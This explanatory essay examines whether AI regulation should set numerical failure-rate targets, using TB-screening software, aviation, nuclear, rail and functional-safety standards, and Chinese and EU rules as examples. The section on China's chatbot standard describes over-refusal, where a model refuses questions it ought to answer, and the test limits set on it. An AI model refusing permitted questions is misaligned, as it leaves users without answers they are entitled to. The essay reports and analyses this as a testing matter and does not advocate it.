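# Should AI regulation set numerical targets for acceptable failure rates?

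## What a numerical failure-rate target has to specify

Safety regulators can state how much danger a company may leave in a product either as a number or in a word such as "acceptable". The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance to makers of large aircraft, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), allows a system failure that would kill several people on the order of once in a billion flight hours, or less often. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act gives no figure. It requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to reduce the residual risk, meaning the risk left after all safety measures are in place, until it "is judged to be acceptable". *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China and found that no major framework puts a measurable value on acceptable risk.

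Whether AI law should contain such values is a matter of dispute. A bare number would settle little, though. Nobody can test "one in a billion" without knowing one in a billion of what, under which conditions and on whose evidence. A target that a regulator can enforce, and that a developer can aim at, has six parts:

- the event that counts as a failure
- the denominator, which may be a use, an hour, a person or a year
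- the level, meaning the rate itself
- the operating domain, meaning the stated conditions in which the system has approval to work
- the confidence level, meaning how often the test procedure would give a correct bound if someone repeated it many times
- the party that checks

Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis is a convenient example because much of the evidence is public. The World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended such programs since 2021 as a substitute for a human reader. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the program gives each image an abnormality score and the user sets a threshold. People whose images score above it get further tests, usually on a sputum sample.

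### The six parts, worked through on a chest X-ray

If the failure is a missed case, where a patient has tuberculosis but the program scores the image below the threshold, somebody has to establish who has tuberculosis. WHO (2024), in a draft specification for manufacturers who want its approval, asks for laboratory confirmation as well as a clinical standard, and does not accept studies that only measure agreement between readers. Laboratory confirmation is expensive, and leaving people untested makes the failure rate uncertain. Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, screened 52,835 people in Uganda with a program called qXR, which scores images from 0 to 1. About 83% scored below 0.1 and were not asked for sputum, so nobody knows how many of them were ill. With the same software and scans, the program caught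 89.9% of all cases at a threshold of 0.1 if 0.1% of the untested people were ill, but only 74.5% if 0.3% were, which is the estimated national rate.

The choice of denominator can change how a result looks just as much. WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* recommends screening the general population where at least 0.5% of people have the disease. At that minimum, a program that catches 89.9% of cases misses about one in ten of the people who are ill, or about one in 2,000 of the people it screens. Both figures are correct, but a manufacturer will probably prefer to report the second because it makes the failure rate look lower.

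Levy and Perl's own example, an emergency braking system for cars, has a similar problem. They set the limit at one failure in a billion operating hours, but their proposed test gives a failure probability per altered camera image, and they don't convert one into the other in the example. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so one failure per billion images would mean roughly one per 28,000 hours if failures on successive images were independent. They probably aren't, and a single misread image wouldn't necessarily stop the car from braking.

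For the level, Sung and colleagues cite WHO's minimum for a high-sensitivity screening test, which should flag at least 90% of the people who are ill (sensitivity) and clear at least 60% of those who are not (specificity). In 2014 WHO had asked for 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, according to its *Recommendations for tools for systematic screening for TB disease*.

The operating domain is narrower than "chest X-rays". WHO's recommendation covers only tuberculosis of the lungs, in people aged 15 and over, on digital images taken front-to-back or back-to-front. It excludes side views, and WHO does not know whether it holds for older, non-digital films. Even within those limits, results depend on who is screened. In the Ugandan study, 26.0% of participants aged 40 and over scored 0.1 or more, compared with 9.0% of younger participants, although tuberculosis was about equally common in both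 groups. A screening program could therefore meet a limit on false alarms in a town with a younger population and exceed it in an older one, using the same software.

A target also has to specify a confidence level, because without one the same result can pass or fail. Sung and colleagues report 89.9%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86.1% to 92.7%, and WHO's minimum is 90%. On the best estimate, the program fails by a tenth of a point. It fails clearly if the regulator requires the whole interval to lie above 90%, but passes if the regulator requires only that the data be compatible with 90%.

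Tighter intervals require more participants who have the disease, so screening studies, where few participants are ill, have to be larger. WHO's draft recommends more than 3,100 participants for a study of people who come to a clinic with symptoms, assuming that 10% have tuberculosis. For a screening study, it assumes 2% and recommends more than 15,350. Both samples would include about 310 people with the disease.

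Last, a target has to specify who checks whether products meet it. In WHO's 2024 evaluation round, WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software, the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics in Geneva assessed it on an independent platform, and a WHO advisory group judged the results. EATG, a patients' organisation, relayed in *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) that six products met the standard. WHO also considers it essential that developers have no access to the images used in such an evaluation. Under the draft specification, by contrast, manufacturers supply the evidence themselves and must state which studies they led, and WHO can remove a product from its list if an audit finds that it falls short.

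### Two kinds of error, and what "99% accurate" leaves out

A program that reads scans can fail by missing an ill person (a false negative) or by flagging a healthy one (a false positive). Lowering the score threshold for flagging a scan reduces false negatives but increases false positives. At the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5, Sung and colleagues estimated a sensitivity of 79.1% and a specificity of 94.8%. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised sensitivity to 89.9% and cut specificity to 83.6%. A target for missed cases alone is therefore easy to meet, because a program with its threshold set at zero flags everybody.

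Percentages also don't show how many people they represent. The table applies those rates to 100,000 people, of whom 500 (0.5%) have tuberculosis, and adds two hypothetical programs for comparison.

| Program | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| qXR, threshold 0.5 | 396 | 104 | 5,174 | 7.1% | 94.7% |
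| qXR, threshold 0.1 | 450 | 50 | 16,318 | 2.7% | 83.6% |
| Imaginary: right for 99% of the ill and 99% of the healthy | 495 | 5 | 995 | 33.2% | 99.0% |
| Imaginary: calls every scan healthy | 0 | 500 | 0 | none given | 99.5% |

The program that identifies nobody as ill has the highest accuracy in the table. Of the two real settings, the one that misses half as many patients is less accurate, because healthy people outnumber ill people by 199 to 1 and their results dominate the average. Even a program that is right 99% of the time for both ill and healthy people raises two false alarms for every correct one.

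If the same 99% program is used in a clinic where 10% of patients have tuberculosis, about 92% of its alarms are correct. The difference comes from the share of patients who are ill, which statisticians call the base rate. This is partly why WHO separates the two uses of such programs. It expects fewer than 5% of people to have the disease in screening, and 10% to 20% among patients who arrive at a clinic with signs or symptoms.

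A sensible target for this software therefore needs a figure for each kind of error and a stated base rate. Someone also has to decide how much a missed case matters compared with a false positive. Going from the higher threshold to the lower one finds 54 more patients per 100,000 people and sends 11,144 more healthy people for a laboratory test, about 206 for each extra patient. According to WHO's draft, following up false positives is often prohibitively burdensome in poorer health systems. A rich city and a rural district could reasonably choose different thresholds, and neither could make that choice from statistics alone.

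### Errors, hazards and harms

So far, failure has meant a wrong reading, but a failure rate can count other things. An error rate measures how often the output is wrong. A hazard rate measures how often the system creates a situation that could cause harm, whether or not harm follows. A harm rate measures how often people get hurt.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, explain how a fault in an automated car can lead to harm. A car that brakes too weakly endangers a pedestrian only if one is nearby, and the pedestrian is harmed only if nobody and nothing prevents the accident. The probability of harm thus depends on how often the fault appears, how long the car operates where the fault matters, and how often someone or something can still prevent the accident. Risk combines that probability with the severity of the harm.

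At the higher threshold, the chest X-ray software makes roughly 5,280 errors per 100,000 people. Most are false alarms, which a follow-up test can correct. The more serious hazard is that about 104 ill people go home untested. WHO notes that about half of the tuberculosis found in community surveys is in people who report no symptoms. If the missed patients resemble the rest, also testing everyone who reports symptoms would lower the hazard rate to around 52 per 100,000 without changing the software's error rate. Harm comes later, when the disease gets worse or spreads to a relative, and would be difficult to trace back to one scan months afterwards.

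A regulator has to choose whether to count errors, hazards or harms. Error rates are the easiest to measure before a product goes on sale, but they are the furthest from what the public cares about. Harm rates are the closest, but the data become available late and depend on clinics and patients as well as on the developer. Hazard rates fall in between, and to use them the regulator has to specify which safeguards surround the system.

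### How much force the number has

Two targets with the same six parts can still differ in what happens when a system misses them.

A binding limit serves as the acceptance criterion, the test that decides whether the remaining risk is low enough for approval. In Levy and Perl's scheme, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs in advance, and the system gets its certificate if and only if the upper bound on its measured failure rate is within the limit.

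An indicative figure, such as the one-in-a-billion figure for aircraft, has less force. The FAA calls its values guidelines, and meeting them provides "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. WHO's target profiles for screening tests are also meant as guidance on what developers should aim for.

A declared figure comes from the developer. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a duty to state a high-risk system's accuracy levels, and the metrics behind them, in its instructions for use. The declared figures help a hospital compare products, but the article sets no minimum value and requires only that the developer reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

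A relative benchmark replaces the absolute figure with a comparison. Nolte and colleagues report that UN and EU rules on automated driving treat risk as unreasonable if it is higher than with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". WHO's 2021 recommendation covers chest X-ray programs that are "not inferior" to the ones its experts had reviewed. Such comparisons are attractive because nobody has to name a tolerable number of deaths or missed cases, but they still require numbers. Regulators still have to measure the comparator, and in the evidence behind WHO's draft, human readers cleared between 14% and 63% of the people without tuberculosis. They also have to decide how far a program can fall below the comparator and still count as "not inferior". The draft uses margins of 10 and 20 percentage points, so if human readers catch 90% of cases, a program that catches a little over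 80% could qualify under the 10-point margin.

An AI can also do better than human experts on one measure and worse on another. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities* reports a test on 500 scans in which the AI had a sensitivity of 96.9%, compared with 80.6% and 82.9% for two radiologists. Its specificity was 63.9%, compared with 93.2% and 95.5% for the radiologists. Whether this AI is "at least as good as a radiologist" depends on how many more false alarms someone would accept to catch one more abnormality.

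### Outcome rules and process-based rules

All of these are outcome rules, or can be part of one, because they concern the result and leave the method to the developer. A process-based rule prescribes how developers must manage risk. Article 9 of the AI Act is mostly process-based. Developers must identify and estimate foreseeable risks, adopt measures against them and test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the Act does not set the thresholds' values. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads "acceptable" as "as low as reasonably practicable", a safety-law standard under which developers keep reducing risk until the next reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Teichmann also points out that the Act covers harms such as bias and loss of privacy but sets no numerical threshold for how much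 of either may remain.

A developer can satisfy a process rule and fail a numerical target, or the reverse. One could carefully follow every step of Article 9 and still sell a program that misses 20% of patients, while a rival with poor records misses only 5%. Levy and Perl object to process documentation on roughly this ground, because it contains no claim about the system's behaviour that a test could refute. But process rules can be useful where testing can't cover every case. Exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex aircraft systems, so the FAA, which has the best-known number in safety engineering, also accepts disciplined development methods as a way to minimise design errors. It expects stricter discipline where a malfunction would do more damage.

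The debate over AI has three main positions. Supporters of binding targets want a public authority to set a failure rate and refuse approval to any system whose developer cannot show that it meets that rate. Their opponents would rely on legal duties and on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Others want regulators to publish numbers as guidance for developers and assessors, but not to pass or fail a system on the number alone.

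## How aviation, nuclear power and functional safety set their numbers

The aviation figure of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. By the FAA's account, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that a new aircraft's systems should together cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check that total proved impractical, so they assumed that at most 100 different system failures could destroy an aircraft and gave each an equal share of the allowed rate, or one in a billion hours.

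None of these inputs was precise. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the aviation trade press, starts from about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and arrives at the same total, on the grounds that a target should improve on the record. The figure of 100 was assumed rather than counted, and an airliner with 300 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total the regulators intended.

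The FAA ties the permitted failure rate to how bad the result would be. Each step up in severity cuts the rate by a factor of 100.

| Effect of the failure | Highest permitted average rate per flight hour | What the FAA expects in service |
|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) | may happen one or more times in each aircraft's life |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) | several times across a number of aircraft |
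| Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | about 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) | a few times across all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) | never, in the life of all aircraft of the type |

The binding rule, section 25.1309 of the US airworthiness regulations, requires any catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but gives no numbers. Those appear in an advisory circular that doesn't have the force of law, and manufacturers may propose another way to show compliance. The FAA can accept a calculated rate up to three times the one-in-a-billion figure as "on the order of" it. But even a much lower calculated rate isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and the FAA makes very few exceptions because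 a failure is improbable.

A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can measure the rate by flying a prototype. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose either of two computers can keep an aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, well within the limit. But if 1% of failures had a shared cause, such as a leak that reaches both computers, they would fail together about once in 10 million hours, a rate 100 times the limit. The FAA therefore expects a separate analysis of whether failures are independent, including whether errors in specification, design or maintenance could affect both computers at once.

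For some equipment, such as escape slides and emergency lights, the FAA has replaced probabilities with requirements for particular design features or reliability demonstrations. So many things can lead to an evacuation that the agency could not define scenarios for calculating how often this equipment would fail when people needed it. An AI system with an open-ended task poses much the same problem, because its developer can't list the situations it will face.

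### Nuclear power: 0.1% of the risks people already run

US nuclear regulators based their goals on the risk to people who live near a plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, an advisory committee urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set quantitative goals, and in 1986 the NRC adopted two. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, the first is that for an average person living within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. The second is that for the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. NRC staff commonly assume about 5 accidental deaths and 20 cancer deaths per 10,000 people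 a year. At those rates, the goals come to about 5 prompt deaths per 10 million people a year and 2 cancer deaths per million.

The NRC chose 0.1% by judging what a plant's neighbours would accept. It considered the figure low enough for them to have "no special concern", and added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. Many industry commenters had wanted 1%.

Operators cannot observe risks this small, and the risks depend on where people live, so NRC staff worked back to limits on events inside the plant. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). Across 100 reactors, that would allow about one such accident a century. The containment building should fail in no more than one in ten of these accidents, which leaves at most one serious release in 100,000 reactor-years. The staff later used the same rate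 for large releases that happen before nearby residents can leave, after estimating from existing risk studies that it would meet the goal for prompt deaths.

In 1986 the NRC also proposed that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it didn't define "large". Staff spent years looking for a definition and concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals behind it. In 1993 the Commission let them stop looking.

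None of these figures is a licensing requirement. NRC staff have described the 1986 statement as "not a regulation", although it influenced later regulatory decisions. In 1990 the Commission judged that risk calculations were still too uncertain for the goals to serve as licensing standards. NRC staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations as a whole are strict enough, and whether an upgrade to existing plants would improve safety enough to justify examining its cost.

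The goals cover deaths but not contaminated land, even though NRC staff cited Chernobyl as evidence that contamination can be a major harm. In 2000 the staff advised against a separate goal for contamination because the tools for predicting it were too weak. The 1983 version of the policy also excluded sabotage, on the grounds that there was no basis for measuring the risk. Deliberate misuse of AI would be at least as hard to fit into a goal of this kind.

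The NRC recently declined to set a binding number for acceptable risk in Part 53, its new licensing route for advanced reactors. One commenter had asked for a specific figure. The NRC (2026) disagreed, replying that the 0.1% goals are one acceptable approach and that applicants may propose others. It told other commenters that no single requirement determines whether a plant is "safe enough". *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), published by the law firm K&L Gates, quotes the agency as adding that the objectives an applicant proposes are not a "real-time requirement" that the operator must continuously demonstrate.

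Some supporters of nuclear power would have preferred a firmer standard. The Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group, complains in *Part 53* that most applicants will use the established benchmarks anyway to reduce their regulatory risk, so the benchmarks will become a standard that no one has clearly stated. The NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), published for comment in August, describes risk measures and objectives that its staff would accept. It may give applicants some of the predictability they want, but as guidance it won't oblige them to use a particular number.

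### Britain: two limits with a duty between them

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) uses two figures, with a legal duty to reduce risks that fall between them. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes an unacceptable region at the top, a broadly acceptable region at the bottom, and a middle region where risks are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE published the first version of this framework in 1988, on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant.

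The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For workers, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE developed the framework for nuclear plants and extended it to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports the same public limits from the UK's nuclear regulator.

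The duty in the middle region often requires more of a company than the limits do. Suppose a plant exposes each of 100 neighbours to a 1 in 20,000 risk of death per year, and a better valve would cut that to 1 in 50,000. Over 30 years the valve would prevent about 0.09 deaths, a benefit of about £180,000 if preventing a death is worth £2 million. The company has to buy the valve unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it may have to pay somewhat more than £180,000. The original risk was already half the upper limit, so the limit alone would not have required the valve.

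The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 gives the duty legal force but doesn't contain the figures. HSE's *Expert guidance on risk management* presents the agency's ALARP documents as guidance to its own staff about what a company should be able to demonstrate.

One of the figures did make it into law, but as a limit on radiation dose. According to University of Glasgow radiation safety material, a worker who received 20 millisieverts of radiation every year would stay within the 1 in 1,000 annual risk until retirement age, and this is the basis for Britain's legal dose limit. The law limits the dose rather than the risk because an employer can measure a dose with a badge but can't measure a worker's probability of dying from it.

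### Rail: comparison first, then a ceiling

European railways have traditionally judged the safety of new systems by comparison. Under the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), a new system must be at least as safe overall as an existing equivalent. A German principle, minimum endogenous mortality, starts from the death rate of the people least likely to die, children between 5 and 15. The railway standard EN 50126 puts this rate at 2 in 10,000 a year and allows a technical system to add no more than 5% to it, which gives a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year.

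EU Regulation 402/2013 gives railways three ways to show that they have controlled a hazard. They can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. A 2015 amendment added failure-rate thresholds for explicit estimates. If the failure of a technical function could lead directly to an accident with many victims, its developer need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is at or below one per billion operating hours. The threshold is one per 10 million hours if the accident would typically affect very few people and kill at least one.

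These figures have more legal force than the FAA's because an EU regulation applies directly, but they are partly meant to restrain regulators. They are the strictest design targets a country can demand before it recognises another country's approval. The regulation also bars their use as targets for a whole national railway. For design mistakes, as opposed to equipment failures, it requires safety and quality processes that match the target.

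### Safety integrity levels and a worked example

A lot of other industrial equipment falls under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, such as closing a valve when pressure gets too high. Engineers call this field functional safety. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each corresponding to a range of dangerous-failure rates. It uses one scale for functions that act at most once a year and another for functions that act more often or all the time.

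| Level | Acts rarely: average probability of failing when needed | Acts often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For example, the pressure in a chemical plant vessel might rise dangerously once every ten years. Without protection, one in ten of these events would kill someone. The company will tolerate 5 such deaths per million years of operation, and it wants to know how reliable an automatic shutdown has to be.

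- Without protection, the vessel would cause 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 deaths a year, or one a century.
- The tolerable rate is 0.000005 a year.
- The shutdown may therefore fail on 0.000005 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0005 of the occasions when the plant needs it, or 5 in 10,000.

That falls within SIL 3. Put differently, the shutdown has to reduce the risk by a factor of 2,000.

The inputs to this division are much less certain than the answer suggests. If the pressure actually rises once a year, the shutdown must fail no more than 5 times in 100,000, which requires SIL 4. The estimate of one death in ten events also depends on how often people stand near the vessel, which the company could change by moving a walkway.

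IEC 61508 doesn't supply the tolerable rate either. Companies have to get it from a regulator or choose it themselves. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues note in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that British industry widely uses HSE's three regions for such comparisons. But HSE's limits apply to a person's total risk, and a plant usually has more than one hazard. If 20 hazards threatened the same neighbours and shared the 1 in 10,000 limit equally, each would get 5 in a million, as in the example. A company that mistakenly gave the whole limit to this one vessel would conclude, with correct arithmetic, that the shutdown could fail one time in 100, and would build to SIL 1 instead of SIL 3.

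The standard is voluntary in itself, but it gets its force from contracts, from industry-specific standards based on it, and from regulators such as HSE that treat it as evidence of good practice.

### Software gets a grade instead of a failure rate

The numbers don't apply to software in the way they apply to hardware, which people who cite these industries as precedents for AI can easily miss. The shutdown system in the example has a sensor, a computer and a valve. Its designers can allow 500 failures per million demands in total, and might assign 150 to the sensor, 300 to the valve and 50 to the computer's hardware. They don't assign any to the program running on the computer. Instead, its developers have to use the methods that IEC 61508 prescribes for SIL 3 software.

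The reason is that hardware and software fail differently. Components wear out or break at unpredictable moments, but engineers can measure the average rate across thousands of copies. A program doesn't wear out, but if it contains a mistake, every copy will fail whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake occur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) calls the first kind of failure random and the second systematic. It cites the car-industry standard ISO 26262, under which only a change to the design, documentation or a similar factor can remove the cause of a systematic failure.

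This also undermines the calculation with two flight computers. A second computer protects against a broken chip in the first, but if both run the same program, both can produce the same error at the same time. The shared cause then accounts for all the software failures, not 1% of them. Writing two different programs can help, though teams working from the same faulty specification may still build the same fault into both.

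Part 3 of IEC 61508 therefore grades software by how its developers worked. It lists techniques for each stage of development and rates how strongly it recommends them at each SIL. For example, it recommends tests that execute every statement of the program at SIL 1 and highly recommends them from SIL 2 upwards. It highly recommends a much more demanding kind of test only at SIL 4. This test shows that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard also describes a statistical route for existing software with a long record of use, but most new safety software is assessed by its development methods.

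DO-178C, a standard the FAA recognises for aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work. DO-178C explicitly does not assign a failure rate to any level, so an engineer can't treat "level A" as a failure rate of one in a billion in a safety calculation.

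An airliner's one-in-a-billion figure for a catastrophic failure thus rests partly on a calculation, which covers hardware faults, and partly on an unquantified judgement that a team following level A practices will leave few enough dangerous mistakes in the code. Aviation is a good precedent for setting a target for a whole function, such as keeping an aircraft under control, but a weak one for requiring developers to show a failure rate for a program.

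Khlaaf argues that methods based on random failures suit machine learning even less than they suit ordinary software, because they concentrate on individual parts, whereas harm from an AI system can come from the whole design or from how people use it. She still uses likelihood estimates. In an illustrative risk assessment, she rates biased output from a language model as "occasional", with a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, but doesn't state whether this is per answer, per user or per year. She mainly proposes defining the operating domain first, because she thinks a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks without one.

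The objection is strongest where nobody can say what a representative sample of inputs would be. It is probably too strong for narrower systems. A trained model makes the same mistake on the same image every time, so its errors are systematic, but the images it receives vary, and a tester can measure how often it errs across them. The chest X-ray program in Uganda, for example, missed just over 10% of people with tuberculosis even at its lower threshold. SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a function to fail in less than 10% of the cases where it is needed. The program isn't an industrial shutdown system and doesn't have to meet a SIL, but the comparison gives a sense of how far a useful medical classifier is from the worked example's 5 in 10,000.

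### What the new AI standards do about it

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, barely mentions AI. In its software tables, it advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. Standards bodies have since started to address AI, mostly by extending the approach based on development methods.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI in safety-related systems by how it is used and by how well existing methods can deal with it. Class I technology can satisfy existing functional-safety standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods to achieve the properties they need. For class III, no known set of methods is sufficient. A small model whose behaviour engineers can check completely might belong in class I, while a large neural network would usually need at least the additional methods of class II. The report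 gives only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is being developed to provide requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for AI in cars, covers selecting training data, testing the model, monitoring it after release and arguing that the result is safe. Developers may need to use the vehicle's safety requirements to set numerical performance targets for a particular model, such as how often it can fail to detect a pedestrian at a given distance. The document doesn't set a single failure rate for all AI.

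Aviation is moving in the same direction. The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been drafting a process standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) opened a consultation on AI trustworthiness. It builds on earlier concept papers in which EASA proposed "learning assurance", a counterpart to the development discipline behind DO-178C. Developers would define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, and quantify how well the model performs on new data. A safety calculation could then include a term for the model's errors, which such calculations have never had for ordinary software. The term would be valid only for inputs within the operating domain, so the aircraft would also need a reliable way to detect inputs outside it.

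## Which AI rules set numbers today and which do not

Levy and Perl's finding that no major AI framework puts a measurable value on acceptable risk is right about the main statutes. Figures do appear lower down, in technical standards, footnotes and the conditions for particular types of product. They count very different things, though, from objectionable answers in a test to deaths on the road, and only some of them oblige anybody to do anything. (Laws on the most capable general-purpose models, and the developers' own safety frameworks, mostly use capability thresholds instead.)

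### China: nine acceptable answers in ten

China has the most explicit figures for chatbots. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), known as GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. Its main text requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to contain none of 31 listed risks. The risks include incitement to subvert state power, terrorism, pornography, discrimination, theft of trade secrets and invasion of privacy. For sensitive services such as medical information, they also include content that is grossly wrong or no help to the user.

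An appendix describes the test. The tester builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions, draws at least 1,000 of them and has people judge the model's answers. Keyword filters or classification models then judge the answers to a draw at least as large. The model being tested should reach 90% in both rounds.

Suppose people find 900 of 1,000 answers acceptable and the model passes. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 1,000), or 0.95 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the true rate on questions of this kind runs from about 88% to 92%. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass such a test about one time in six, and one with a true rate of 91% would fail about one time in eight. If the developer of the 89% model could draw a fresh sample after each failure, the model would have roughly a 60% chance of passing within five attempts.

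The 90% requirement doesn't specify a confidence level, so 900 acceptable answers out of 1,000 are enough. A regulator that wanted 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 90% would have to require about 917.

The margin of 2 points also applies only to questions like those in the bank. Testers choose those questions to cover the 31 risks. A model that fails on 10% of them probably gives objectionable answers much less often in ordinary use, because most people don't ask about subjects such as subversion.

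The score also depends on the mix of questions in the bank, which will produce a higher score if many of them are easy. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14, which comes to 1,130. In a bank of 2,000, the tester can distribute the remaining 870 freely. An average can also hide a complete failure on one subject. If four of the risks, including the promotion of terrorism, have 50 questions each, a model could fail all 200 of those questions, answer everything else acceptably and score 90%. Unlike the FAA's permitted rates, the Chinese pass rate doesn't vary with severity, so a terrorist slogan counts the same as a breach of business ethics.

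A model that refused every question would do well in this test, since a refusal contains few of the listed risks. Two further tests, each with at least 300 questions, address this. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The questions it ought to answer have to cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age and health, so a developer can't pass by blocking every sensitive word. A chatbot, like the chest X-ray program, can make two kinds of error, and these tests set a separate limit for each.

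The remaining figures concern training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, the developer has to check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". The developer checks again after collection, then filters all the data. According to the appendix, human reviewers should find at least 96% of the filtered data acceptable, in a sample of at least 4,000 items for each type of data, and an automated check of at least a tenth of the data should find at least 98% acceptable. The automated figure is probably higher because software misses things that a person would recognise. It is also easier to reach than it looks, because the developer may have cleaned the data with the same keywords and classifiers that later check it. Even a 2% failure rate would allow 20 million unacceptable documents in a dataset of a billion.

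All these numbers measure things several steps removed from harm. The training-data figures measure what goes into a model, and the output figure measures errors or, at most, hazards. These rules don't require anyone to show how often an answer led to an injury, a crime or a loss of privacy.

#### How a recommended standard gains force

The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so a company doesn't break the law just by departing from it. China's filing process still gives companies a reason to follow it. Under rules adopted in 2023, providers of generative AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China wrote the standard mainly for these services, and the standard's introduction lists filing, testing and evaluation among the work it supports. Officials reviewing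 a filing can use the standard's tests, and a provider whose model fails them will have trouble arguing that the model is safe.

The 90% pass rate and the 5% limit on data sources are in the document's main text, as things a provider "shall" do. The refusal rates and the 96% and 98% figures appear only in the appendix, which is labelled "for reference". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models. Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, so leading Chinese developers probably expected to meet its thresholds.

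### Driverless vehicles in the EU: a death rate in a footnote

The EU has come closer to setting a limit on harm. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles such as shuttles, robotaxis and trucks that drive between fixed hubs. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

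A footnote offers 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative criterion that manufacturers could consider for bringing a system to market. The figure is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can demonstrate that these lead to no unreasonable risk.

The EU's small-series scheme allows up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 12 hours a day, together they would drive about 6.6 million hours a year. At the footnote's rate, the fleet would be involved in one death roughly every 18 months. Showing such a rate before launch would take far more driving than a test fleet can do.

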